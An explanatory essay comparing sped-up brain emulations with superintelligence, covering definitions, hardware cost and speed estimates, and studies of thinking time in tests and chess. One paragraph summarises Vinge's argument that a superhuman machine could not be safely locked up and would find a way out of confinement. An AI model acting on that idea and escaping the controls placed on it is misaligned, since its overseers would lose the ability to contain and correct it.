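# Can Brain Emulations with Enhanced Speed and Memory Match a Superintelligence?

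## What is being compared?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of running a human mind as software. Engineers would map a particular brain's wiring, measure how its cells behave, and write a program that reproduces both closely enough to think and act as that brain would. Nobody has done this for a person, and the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that nobody had done it for a fly either. The idea attracts interest partly because engineers could run an emulation (the usual short name for such a program) faster than the original brain, attach more memory to it, or copy it.

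Brain emulations with enhanced speed and memory are usually compared with a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds people, including large groups of experts, at almost all cognitive tasks. A person who could think for a thousand years in an afternoon and forget nothing might be able to do whatever such a system does. But some tasks might need a different kind of mind, and extra time would not help with those. Whether an emulation could match a superintelligence depends a good deal on what the terms mean.

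### Copied minds and designed minds

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model a "simulation" if its outputs match those of its target, whatever happens inside it, and an "emulation" if it produces the same outputs from the same internal causes. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may copy the writer's style convincingly, but if a user asks about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent one. An emulation would retrieve the actual memory or report that it had none.

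An emulation must also be able to learn. Zanichelli and colleagues include plasticity, the changes in connections between neurons by which a brain learns, among their minimum requirements. These changes include the growth of new connections and the pruning of old ones. Plasticity is essential for a mind that is supposed to use thousands of extra years, because without it the mind would keep only what it wrote down.

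An AI built from scratch is one that people design and train without copying any brain. Today's language models are examples. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* compares them to aeroplanes, which fly with jet engines and metal frames rather than feathers and muscles. Such a system may learn from human writing, but its designers can give it a memory, speed and way of working that no brain has.

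Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a level of ability that either kind of mind could reach. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), uses the term for a system at the median human level on most cognitive tasks. An emulation of a typical person, running at the speed of the original brain, would meet that definition from the start.

People disagree about whether any AI built from scratch already meets that standard. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither gave a definition or a test. Researchers have never agreed on one. Part of the confusion comes from mixing up the breadth of a system's abilities with their level. Musser,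 in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, gives the pocket calculator as an example of a superhuman but narrow machine, and the first large language models as examples of general but barely articulate ones.

### The bar for superintelligence

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) gave an early definition of a superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes the cleverest people in nearly every field, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. He excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects, although they can do things that no individual can. They also do much worse than one brain at many tasks. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

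Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar. Their ASI (artificial general superintelligence) must outperform large groups of experts on virtually all tasks that people care about. This excludes DeepMind's AlphaGo and AlphaFold, which are each superhuman in only one domain (playing Go and predicting protein shapes). As a concrete test, Genewein and colleagues imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology and textbooks of 2010. An ASI must reliably outperform that group in a tenth of the time or less.

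To meet this standard, a single emulation would have to achieve more in one year than ten thousand experts do in ten. The experts would put in 100,000 years of work, so the emulation would need a speed-up factor (seconds of thought per second of outside time) of 100,000 just to match their hours. For fifty thousand experts, the factor would be 500,000. Even with equal hours, the emulation might achieve less, because the group starts with thousands of specialisms and the emulation would have to learn most of them. But the standard covers only what a system achieves and how soon. Genewein and colleagues do not require an ASI to think in a way that people cannot, so speed alone might be enough to meet it.

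People with better tools can do more, and in the extreme case they could pass any test of superintelligence by building a superintelligence and giving it the problem. Genewein and colleagues chose 2010 technology to rule this out. A comparison with emulations must also rule it out, or the answer is trivially yes, because the emulation could spend a few thousand years on AI research and then give the problem to the superintelligence it built.

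### Faster, more numerous or better

The distinction between a faster mind and a better one goes back at least to the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that people could not safely lock up a superhuman machine. He asked readers to imagine being shut in their own home by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. He thought the prisoner would surely find a way out over some years of the prisoner's time. Vinge called a mind with human abilities but much greater speed "weak superhumanity". He guessed that it would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, which at that speed is tens of thousands of years for the mind itself.

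Vinge used "strong superhumanity" to mean a mind that differs from a human one in more than its speed. He admitted that he could not say precisely what such a mind would be like, though he thought the difference would be profound, and he asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast, would ever arrive at a human insight. Because he defined weak superhumanity by how one would make it and strong superhumanity only as something more, his definitions leave an awkward gap between the two.

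Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* makes a finer division, into three forms of superintelligence. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises these and illustrates them with a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. Bostrom's simplest example is a brain emulation running on fast hardware. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes his estimate that an emulation running at ten thousand times human speed could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, he estimates, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

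A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds, so numerous or so well organised that they far outperform any existing group. A firm takes a small step towards this when it hires more staff. How much adding minds helps depends on whether the work can be divided into parts. Ten people searching the internet for the same fact will find it only slightly sooner than one person, whereas one person running at ten times the speed would find it in a tenth of the time.

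A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent", as Pablo and Leo describe Bostrom's idea in *Quality superintelligence*. It can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot. People differ from each other in a similar way on a smaller scale. Some otherwise able people cannot recognise a simple tune, and playing it more slowly, or to ten of them at once, does not give them that ability.

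Vinge's weak superhumanity is the same as Bostrom's speed superintelligence, and his strong superhumanity is closest to Bostrom's quality superintelligence. An emulation can run faster on faster hardware, and copying it produces more of them. It is much less obvious how an emulation would become qualitatively smarter, and most of the disagreement about emulations is over whether it would need to in order to match a superintelligence.

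It can be hard to tell speed from quality from results alone. Ben Goertzel, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that he could have done everything Astra did, only more slowly. AGI Society reported that within days of Huang's and Brockman's statements, OpenAI also disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. A stronger internal model had generated the proof, which was still awaiting independent review. Even a correct proof would not show that the model thinks in ways people can't, because a mathematician with a few thousand more years might have found it too.

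Bostrom also distinguished each form's direct reach, which is what it can do by itself, from its indirect reach, which is what it could do by first creating the others. He thought all three had the same indirect reach, since each could eventually build the other two. The loophole that Genewein and colleagues closed is a case of indirect reach. The interesting comparison between an emulation and a superintelligence is therefore about direct reach, or what the enhanced human mind can work out by its own thinking.

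### Finite minds and the ideal limit

The superintelligence in this comparison is bounded, meaning it has finite time, memory and computing power. Genewein and colleagues list some of the limits that apply to every machine. Signals cannot travel faster than light, erasing information takes energy, and some mathematical questions have no general method of solution. Experiments on living things or whole economies cannot be sped up unless someone can simulate them accurately enough. These limits apply to both an emulation and an AI built from scratch. Either would have to wait a month for a month-long experiment, though an emulation with a speed-up factor of a million would experience that month as about 83,000 years.

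AIXI, a mathematical ideal, is at the far end of the scale. It starts with every hypothesis about its surroundings that a computer program could express, and gives simpler hypotheses more weight. As it observes more, it shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predicted well, and at each step it chooses the action with the highest expected long-run reward. Other agents may do better in particular worlds, but none scores higher on average across all the worlds a program could describe, with simpler worlds counting for more. AIXI is uncomputable, meaning that no machine, however large, can carry out the full calculation, and real systems can only approximate it. Both an emulation and any superintelligence that could be built would fall short of AIXI, so an emulation's failure to match it would not be evidence of a weakness specific to human minds.

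### The enhancements

"More speed and memory" covers several different changes, and one mental arithmetic problem is enough to distinguish them. To multiply 47 by 86, most people work out 47 times 80, remember the result, 3,760, while they work out 47 times 6, and then add 282 to get 4,042.

- A higher speed-up factor leaves all these steps as they are and completes them sooner. The emulation gains subjective time, which is time as it lives it: outside time multiplied by the speed-up factor.
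- More long-term memory increases what the mind has stored and can recall later. With enough of it, the emulation might simply remember that the answer is 4,042.
- More working memory increases the number of items that the mind can hold and manipulate at once, which in people is around four or five. The emulation could keep all the partial results in view together, and could do the same with much longer sums.
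- External notes, such as a sheet of paper or a file, store the partial results outside the mind. They can be as long as one likes, but the emulation has to read them back, and it takes in only as much at a time as its working memory holds.

Making an emulation faster or giving it external notes requires no change to the mind itself, but enlarging its memory might, because a brain's memory is part of its wiring rather than a separate store that an engineer could replace. Memory is easier to expand in an AI built from scratch. Genewein and colleagues write that digital systems' advantages in working memory and memorisation grow with computing power, and that current models already memorise large parts of the internet.

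### Three tests

The claim that one mind "can do" what another does may mean three things. A mind matches a superintelligence in principle if it could complete the same task given enough time and storage. It matches in time if it finishes while the result still matters, and in cost if the work costs a similar amount.

Suppose a storm will reach a city in three days, and forecasting its path takes a million billion (10<sup>15</sup>) additions and multiplications. A person with pencil and paper could do them all in principle, but at one step a second, with no breaks and no limit on lifespan, the person would need about 32 million years. An emulation of that person running a million times faster would still need about 32 years. To finish within three days, it would have to run nearly four billion times faster than the person.

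Even then, the emulation would be extremely inefficient at arithmetic. Bostrom's 1998 estimates of the brain's processing power range from 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second. On those figures, an emulation that does one multiplication per subjective second uses at least a hundred trillion operations for each multiplication, while an ordinary program needs roughly one. Faster hardware does not improve this ratio, because the emulation uses the same number of operations per subjective second at any speed.

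In practice, the emulation would write a weather program and run it on an ordinary computer, as human forecasters do and as DeepMind's imaginary experts could have done in 2010. With that help, it passes all three tests easily. The harder cases are tasks that nobody knows how to write an ordinary program for, so the emulation has to spend its own time thinking them through.

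## How fast could a brain emulation run, and at what cost?

The case for very fast emulations starts from how slow neurons are. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second (200 is a common figure), while an ordinary processor runs at two billion or more cycles a second. An electrical pulse travels along a nerve fibre at up to about 120 metres per second, while a signal in a cable travels at roughly 200 million. Both ratios are between one and ten million, and a speedup of that size would be enough for Bostrom's emulation that does a thousand years of work in a day.

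The achievable speed-up is smaller than that ratio, because one processor cycle does far less work than a brain does between two firings of a neuron. All 86 billion neurons in a human brain operate at once. A single processor core that does two billion operations a second would take 43 seconds to do one operation for each of them, and each neuron needs many more than one. A neuron's voltage changes between firings as inputs arrive, so a simulation usually recalculates it every 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 times per second of brain time, even if the neuron fires only once in that second.

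Engineers can divide an emulation's work among many processors, but only up to a point. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala 2012) cites Amdahl's law, by which *n* processors make a program 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*) times faster if a fraction *f* of it can run in parallel. When 99 percent of the work runs in parallel, 20,000 processors make the program just under 100 times faster, and adding more cannot raise the speedup past 100. Communication is the hardest part of an emulation to divide, because a neuron on one chip cannot react to a neuron on another until the signal arrives.

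### Computing power and memory

Nobody knows how much biological detail an emulation can leave out, so estimates of the computing power it needs vary enormously. A 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom gave a range of 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>30</sup> operations per second, as Zanichelli and colleagues note. According to Sotala, the roadmap treated 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> as most likely and projected that this much power would cost a million dollars sometime between 2019 and 2044. The early end was too optimistic, since supercomputers that reach 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second now typically cost $600 million, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

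For their own estimates, Zanichelli and colleagues use a model of moderate detail. It divides each neuron into five connected compartments and tracks the channels that let charged atoms in and out of each one. Each synapse (the junction where one neuron signals to another) has a pool of resources that runs down with use and then recovers. For a human brain at normal speed, the arithmetic is roughly as follows:

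- 86 billion neurons, at 3.45 million operations per second each, need about 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second.
- 170 trillion synapses, at 80,000 operations per second each, need about 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup>.

The total is still about 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup>, because synapses account for 98 percent of it. This is close to the rounded figure of 10<sup>19</sup> in Zanichelli and colleagues' summary. The neuron figure also looks reasonable. It works out to 690 operations per millisecond for each compartment, within their range of a few hundred to well over a thousand for this type of model.

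The number of synapses is much less certain. Zanichelli and colleagues' summary does not settle the human count, and *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (Wang, Theilman and colleagues, 2025) uses 10<sup>15</sup>, about six times the estimate above. If that figure is right, the synapses would need about six times the computing power and memory.

Even with the lower count, the calculation is too big for most computer clusters. A brain's connections are sparse and irregular, so a simulation of them has to use a chip's general-purpose circuits. On those, Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, does about 67 trillion operations per second, so the emulation would need about 209,000 of them. xAI's Colossus cluster had 100,000 when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote, enough for about 7 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, half of what the emulation needs.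 Zanichelli and colleagues are more optimistic because they compare the requirement with the cluster's theoretical peak of more than 10<sup>20</sup>. That peak relies on special circuits for multiplying large, dense grids of numbers, which is most of the work in training AI models.

Most of the calculation is unnecessary. Neurons in the cortex fire perhaps one to five times a second, so nothing happens at a given synapse in more than 99.9 percent of the steps. An event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a signal arrives, using around 100 operations to calculate how far it has recovered since the last one. If the average neuron fires once a second, each synapse needs 100 operations per second instead of 80,000.

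The total falls by much less, because the voltages in the neurons' compartments change continuously and still need an update at every step. The neurons therefore still need 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, which limits the overall saving to about 47-fold. Zanichelli and colleagues expect savings of several orders of magnitude even with these neurons, but on these figures that seems too high for a human brain.

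Emulating learning adds back some of the computing requirements. Zanichelli and colleagues' model has no long-term plasticity, and they acknowledge that it could not form new memories. Including plasticity means storing extra numbers for every synapse, such as a trace of its recent activity. This roughly doubles the memory required and may double the computation per synapse. With some allowance for inefficiency, the emulation would then need between 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> and 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second.

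At that level, memory becomes the bigger problem. Each synapse takes up about 16 bytes, or 32 with plasticity, though engineers could store some of the numbers less precisely. Together, the synapses would take up three to five petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the emulation would need roughly 40,000 to 60,000 of them just to store its synapses. It could need only 20,000, or even 10,000, if engineers deleted the weakest synapses, perhaps half to nine-tenths of the total. Nobody has tested whether a detailed brain model still works after losing that many synapses.

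An H100 rents for about $2 an hour, so 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour, and the range from 10,000 to 40,000 chips costs $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. El Capitan, a supercomputer in California, has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory and does 1.74 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, which on paper is enough to run one emulation at about human speed.

### The time available for each step

An emulation that runs faster than a brain has to finish each step sooner. Each step covers 100 microseconds of subjective time, so the computer has 100 microseconds to complete it at human speed, 20 at five times human speed, and 10 at ten times.

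Suppose the emulation runs on 20,000 H100s. Each chip then handles 4.3 million neurons, and each neuron needs 345 operations per step, for a total of about 1.5 billion operations per chip. An H100 can do around 130 trillion general-purpose operations per second with lower-precision numbers, so the neurons alone take about 11 microseconds. At five times human speed, each step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves 9 to process the synapses and exchange signals with other chips. At ten times human speed, each step lasts only 10 microseconds, which is too short even for the neurons. The maximum is a little below nine times human speed, even if communication takes no time.

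This ceiling depends on the number of chips. With 40,000, each would have half as many neurons and would finish a step in under 6 microseconds, so the emulation might run at up to 17 times human speed. Beyond that, the network becomes the obstacle, because at 100 times human speed a step lasts one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to go from one chip to another and back.

Programmers can get around part of this. Signals in a brain also take time to arrive, so chips do not have to exchange them at every step. When Wang and colleagues simulated a fruit fly's brain on ordinary processors, every signal took 1.8 milliseconds of brain time to reach its target, so the processors could run ten steps of 0.1 milliseconds before communicating. The same method would give a human emulation's network about ten times longer to deliver each batch of signals, though the chips would still have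 to do their own calculations.

Better hardware will help, but the relevant parts improve slowly. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak processing power has grown about threefold every two years, while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold and the bandwidth between chips 1.4-fold. At that rate, a tenfold increase in the bandwidth between chips would take almost 14 years.

An emulation that ran at five times human speed and cost $40,000 an hour would cost $8,000 per subjective hour, far more than a human expert or an AI model. A thousand subjective years would cost about $70 billion and take two centuries in the outside world. DeepMind's test for a superintelligence required a speed-up factor of at least 100,000. At a factor of five, the emulation would need 20,000 years to do what a system running at 100,000 times human speed could do in one. It might still match the experts in principle,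 but it would be far too slow and expensive.

### Simulations on the scale of a human brain

Even a factor of five is far beyond what anyone has achieved with a network of this size. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses in *Digital Twin Brain*. One second of brain time took 65 seconds to compute when the neurons fired seven times a second on average, 78.8 seconds at 15 firings, and 118.8 seconds at 30. Lu, Du and colleagues (2024) published the same timings in *Nature Computational Science*. The often-quoted speed of 1/120 of real time is the result for the highest of these firing rates.

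This was much faster than earlier attempts. A simulation of only 1.86 billion neurons on Japan's K computer took 2,481 seconds for each second of brain time. But an emulation at five times human speed would have to run more than 300 times faster than Lu and colleagues' best result. It would also have more than three times as many synapses, and its neurons would be more complicated. Lu and colleagues used "leaky integrate-and-fire" neurons, which add up their inputs, gradually lose charge, and fire when the total crosses a threshold.

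Lu and colleagues say memory access and communication limited the simulation's speed. It ran on 14,012 graphics chips, so a shortage of processors does not explain the limit. Some small regions of the brain have up to 35 times as many outgoing connections as others, which makes it hard to spread the traffic evenly between chips. The neurons in the busiest network fired more than four times as often as those in the quietest one, yet the simulation took less than twice as long. Much of the running time must therefore go to work that does not depend on how often neurons fire. This limits how much time event-driven simulation can save by computing only when neurons fire.

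None of these simulations was an emulation of a person. Lu and colleagues used brain scans with a resolution of three millimetres to estimate how strongly regions connect, and filled in the individual connections at random. More recently, a team at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany showed that a network of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections could run on the JUPITER supercomputer. In Tangermann's *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, the researcher Thomas Nowotny warns that matching the brain's size is not enough to simulate it.

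More realistic neurons have so far required far more hardware. *CerebroSim* (2026), a paper about a newer whole-brain simulator, describes a mouse cortex model with 9 million biologically detailed neurons that ran on 145,728 nodes of Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, or about 60 neurons per node. By comparison, Lu and colleagues fitted about six million simple neurons on each chip.

### Small networks at high speed

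Small networks can run much faster than biology. Kurth, Senk and colleagues (2021), in *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density*, ran a full-scale model of a small patch of cortex faster than real time on one conventional computer node. They wanted the extra speed to study learning and development, which take hours or days in a living brain.

Other groups use neuromorphic chips, whose design borrows from the brain. Intel's Loihi 2, for example, keeps memory next to its processors and sends a message only when a neuron fires. Wang and colleagues put the wiring of a fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons, on 12 of these chips. They used a simple integrate-and-fire model for the neurons and kept the synapses fixed. In one test, they stimulated about 20 sugar-sensing neurons, and the chips simulated a second of brain activity in 54 milliseconds, about 19 times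 faster than real time.

However, only about 0.3 percent of the fly's neurons were active in the sugar test, and the average firing rate across the network was just 0.1 per second. When Wang and colleagues made every neuron fire once a second, the speed-up fell from 19 to 3.6. At five firings a second the chips barely kept up with real time, and at 40 they ran nearly six times slower than real time. Longer time steps of one millisecond raised the speed-up in the sugar test to about 80, but at five firings a second they made the simulation only 25 percent faster. A thinking human brain would be much more active than the fly's was in the sugar test, so the 19-fold speed-up is a poor guide to how fast a human emulation could run.

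In *FPGAFly*, Ye (2026) ran a model of a fly's entire central nervous system on a single FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The model ran slightly faster than real time on ordinary test images, but slower than real time when the input was very bright. Ye also lists an earlier system that used 35 FPGAs to simulate a patch of cortex at 20 times real time.

The BrainScaleS-2 chip, from Heidelberg University, models each neuron with a small analogue circuit instead of calculating the neuron's voltage step by step. The circuit's voltage rises and falls as a real neuron's would, but about a thousand times faster. A single chip has only 512 neurons and 131,072 synapses. *The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system* (Ilmberger and Schemmel, 2025) describes a way to connect 24 chips in one enclosure, and later at least 120 in a rack.

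| Simulation | Neurons | Connections | Hardware | Speed relative to biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 graphics chips | 1/119 to 1/65 |
| Ye, fly nervous system | 166,700 | 25.6 million | 1 FPGA | about 1.15 on average |
| Wang and colleagues, fly brain | 140,000 | 15 million (merged) | 12 Loihi 2 chips | 1/6 to 19 |
| Patch of cortex listed by Ye | 77,000 | 300 million | 35 FPGAs | 20 |
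| Ilmberger and Schemmel | up to 12,000 | up to 3 million | up to 24 BrainScaleS-2 chips | about 1,000 |

The fastest system in the table is also the smallest. Giving every synapse in a human brain its own circuit would take about 1.3 billion BrainScaleS-2 chips. Ilmberger and Schemmel attribute the low density of their system largely to old design choices and reused parts, so a new design could be denser, but the improvement would have to be huge.

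### Simpler neurons and custom chips

Simpler neurons would almost entirely remove the obstacle of calculation time. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that an integrate-and-fire neuron needs 4 to 40 operations per millisecond, compared with 3,450 for the five-compartment version. The 11 microseconds of calculation per step would shrink to a fraction of a microsecond, and the ceiling just below nine would disappear. But the memory requirement would hardly change, since almost all of it comes from synapses, and the chips would still have to exchange signals. Lu and colleagues used neurons this simple, and their simulation still ran slower than a real brain.

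It is also unclear whether a person's mind would survive the simplification. Integrate-and-fire neurons leave out the processing that real neurons do in their branches, and Zanichelli and colleagues think only experiments can settle how much of this matters. A more radical shortcut would be to train an ordinary neural network to reproduce the behaviour of a whole brain region and use it in place of the detailed model. This might save a great deal of computing, but the result could be a simulation rather than an emulation. Such a copy might behave normally for a few seconds but diverge from the original over months of thinking.

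Custom chips can place memory beside each processor, so synapse data no longer has to travel back and forth, a problem that simplifying the neurons doesn't solve. A network also costs little to run when few of its neurons are firing. Capacity is still a problem. Hala Point, a large neuromorphic system at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, holds 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. About 75 such systems would have enough neurons for a human brain, but matching its synapses would take more than 1,300.

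A speedup of several hundred or a thousand times would be plausible if engineers could build custom hardware with enough capacity, because BrainScaleS-2 already reaches that speed with known circuits. But for now this is an extrapolation from thousands of neurons to billions. A speedup of about five times is also supported only by a calculation, but that calculation relies on chips that already exist in the necessary numbers.

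### Signal delay at very high speeds

The faster an emulation runs, the longer a fixed delay between chips lasts in the emulation's own time. Ilmberger and Schemmel measured delays of 0.9 to 1.3 microseconds between BrainScaleS-2 chips. At a thousand times biological speed, the longer delay is 1.3 milliseconds for the network, slightly less than the 1.8 milliseconds that signals take in Wang and colleagues' fly model. At ten thousand times, it would be 13 milliseconds, far too slow for neighbouring neurons that normally respond to each other within a millisecond or two. Ilmberger and Schemmel note that users can lower the speed-up if the delay causes problems.

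Shorter distances reduce signal delays. *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop* (2017) describes an older Heidelberg system that ran its circuits at 10,000 times biological speed, with many of them together on one large silicon wafer. But a human emulation on today's chips would fill a building. A signal takes half a microsecond to cross 100 metres of cable, even without delays from switches. At 10,000 times human speed, that is 5 milliseconds of subjective time. This might be acceptable between distant parts of the brain, where real signals can take 10 milliseconds or more, as long as neurons that work closely together sit on the same chip or neighbouring ones.

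At a million times human speed, a signal that takes 10 milliseconds to travel through a brain would have to make the equivalent trip in the machine in 10 nanoseconds. A signal covers two metres of cable in that time, so the whole emulation would have to fit into a space about that size. It would also have to get rid of the heat from the power it used. Simulating the detailed neurons alone would take 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations per second. At the efficiency of an H100, which draws about 700 watts, that would require 1.6 trillion watts, nearly half the average output of all the world's power stations. A million-fold speed-up would therefore need computers thousands of times more efficient than today's and far more compact.

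## Does thinking faster make a person more capable?

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter pointed out in 2012 that speed and intelligence are different quantities. Suppose an emulation lives in a virtual world and its engineers double the speed of both. The emulation would notice no difference. It would still get stuck on the same crossword clues, and if the crossword felt like an hour's work before, it still would, and the clocks in its world would also show an hour.

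A speed-up makes a difference only relative to things that don't speed up too, such as deadlines, rivals and the weather. Even a small speed-up can matter. Sotala points out that a mind running 10 percent faster than an equally skilled rival gains more than an extra month each year.

An emulation that runs ten times as fast as the original person has, in effect, ten times as long before each deadline. How much it gains depends on how much people achieve with extra time and how much of the work has to wait for the outside world.

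### Quicker reactions

People who react faster in simple tasks tend to score higher on intelligence tests. The correlation alone is not enough to determine whether mental speed makes people more intelligent, as some psychologists conclude, or whether some feature of the brain's structure produces both. Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2018), in *Faster, but not smarter*, tested whether speed makes people more intelligent by giving them nicotine through the skin to speed them up.

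The experiment was double-blind, and each of the 47 participants took the tests once with nicotine and once with a placebo. In one task, participants memorised a short list and then judged whether an item was on it. Nicotine shortened their reaction times and the delay before the P3, a brain wave that appears roughly a third of a second after someone notices something relevant. But the researchers found no significant effect on intelligence test scores.

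That result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. An earlier conference summary by the same team, *Faster equals smarter?*, gives a p-value of 0.078 for the test scores, which means chance alone would produce a difference this large about 8 percent of the time. The team estimated that nicotine accounted for 5 percent of the variation in test scores, not much less than the 8 percent for reaction times. The data are consistent with either no effect or a small one.

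Nicotine also does more than speed people up. *Nicotine and Cognition in Cognitively Normal Older Adults* describes an experiment in which a nicotine nasal spray helped the weakest performers and impaired the strongest. Side effects like these could have hidden a benefit from speed in Schubert and colleagues' experiment.

Even a perfect drug experiment would be a poor guide to a thousandfold speed-up, because a drug speeds up some processes in the brain more than others. *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?* (Gonthier, 2023) mentions a theory that quick thinkers reason better because they can use what is in their working memory before it fades. If so, a drug that sped up reasoning but not forgetting would make people smarter. An emulation running a thousand times faster would also forget a thousand times faster, so it would not get this benefit. It would reason as the original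 person does, but with more time. Studies of people working under different time limits are therefore more useful than studies of drugs.

### More time on the same problem

Gonthier gave 295 French university students 18 problems from Raven's matrices, a widely used reasoning test. Each problem shows a grid of figures with one missing, and the student picks which of eight options completes the pattern. One group had ten minutes, another had twenty, and the third had no time limit.

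| Time limit | Average time used | Average score out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 8.0 minutes | 8.5 |
| 20 minutes | 10.1 minutes | 9.2 |
| None | 11.9 minutes | 10.5 |

The students with no limit stopped after about 12 minutes on average, with seven or eight wrong answers. They moved on even though they knew many of their answers were doubtful, putting the average chance of being right at 63 percent.

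Some of the difference between the groups came from time pressure rather than too little time. Twenty minutes is enough for almost everyone to finish, but the students with that limit hurried from the first problem. They were also less accurate than the unlimited group even when they spent as long on a problem. An emulation that felt no time pressure might get this part of the benefit at a speed-up of two times, and running it faster would not increase that part.

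Gonthier concludes that spending longer on a problem brought diminishing returns. On the seventeenth problem, one of the hardest, students with no time limit spent 73 seconds on average and those with a ten-minute limit spent 42, but the limit lowered scores on the hard problems no more than on the easy ones.

In the group without a time limit, students with higher scores spent longer on each problem, especially the difficult ones. *Raving about Ravens* also found that brighter people were quicker on easy problems and slower on hard ones.

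A much larger experiment on the SAT, the American college admissions test, found a similar pattern. Science News' *Extra Time, Math, and the SAT* describes how researchers compared standard-length sections with shorter ones among about 100,000 test-takers in October 2000. The shortest sections had 47 percent fewer questions, so students had almost twice as long for each one. Extra time raised maths scores but had no significant effect on verbal scores, perhaps because more time does not help someone work out the meaning of a word they have never learned.

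*The Impact of Extended Time on SAT Test Performance* (Mandinach, Bridgeman and colleagues, 2005) cites an estimate that extra time raises scores by only about 20 points in maths and less than 10 in the verbal sections, each on a scale from 200 to 800. The weakest students gained nothing, and the researchers explain that extra time doesn't help people who lack an effective way to solve the problem.

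In their own experiment, Mandinach and colleagues gave some students one and a half times the normal time and others double. They found that some extra time helped, but too much might do harm. Double time would have stretched the full test at the time to six hours, so tiredness may be part of the reason.

### What chess players do with more time

Chess covers a wider range of time limits. On the Elo scale, a good club player is rated about 1600, a master 2200 and a world champion around 2800. In *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds* (2025), the computer scientist Kenneth Regan compares faster games with standard tournament games, which allow a player 150 minutes for 60 moves. The quality of play is about 240 Elo points lower in rapid games, which typically allow 25 minutes, and 575 points lower in blitz games, which allow 5 minutes.

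Going from 5 minutes to 25 therefore adds 335 points, or about 144 per doubling. Going from 25 minutes to 150 adds 240, or only about 93 per doubling. That is still a substantial improvement, since a player 240 points stronger than an opponent can expect to score about 80 percent against them.

A thousandfold speed-up is about ten more doublings, and would give a player 2,500 hours of thought for those 60 moves. If each doubling added 93 points, a player rated 2800 would reach about 3730 and overtake Stockfish 16, a chess program that Regan lists at 3544. But if the gains kept shrinking at the rate they did between blitz and standard chess, they would total only about 400 points however long the game lasted, and the player would never catch the program. Three time limits are too few to establish which would happen, though it seems more likely that the gains would keep shrinking than that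 they would suddenly level off at 93 points per doubling.

Much of chess skill does not depend on long thought. A strong player sees good moves within seconds that a weak player may not find in an hour. Blitz players have little time to search through possible moves and rely mostly on recognising familiar patterns, yet *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* found that blitz results accounted for up to 81 percent of the variation in players' overall ratings.

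Some chess research even seems to show that thinking longer makes moves worse. The economist Uwe Sunde and two colleagues compared each move in professional games with a chess program's choice. An early version of their study, *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022), covers more than 80,000 moves from almost 1,600 games. LMU's *Complex decisions* (2026) reports that slower moves were worse on average, even after the researchers accounted for how difficult the position was for a computer. Goldhammer, Naumann and Greiff (2015) similarly found that, among 230 people who took Raven's matrices, longer response times went with fewer correct answers overall.

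Regan found an extreme case among players rated between 2000 and 2200 at a world senior team championship. They played at a level of about 3235 when they moved within 10 seconds, and about 1235 when they took 10 to 15 minutes.

People move at once when they see a good move and stop to think when they don't, so long thinking is more likely a sign of trouble than its cause. We therefore can't conclude that these players should have thought less. When they had less than three minutes left on the clock, their level fell to about 1540, which suggests that time pressure makes people play worse.

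Sunde thinks that people who fail to grasp a position quickly find it hard to calculate their way through it. If he is right, extra time would help an emulation least with the problems it fails to grasp quickly, which are the ones where it would most need the time.

### Time to learn

All these studies measure what people can do with the knowledge they already have. Students taking the SAT, for example, don't learn a new subject partway through a section. An emulation with a thousand subjective years could learn a new subject, practise it, and return to the question as an expert.

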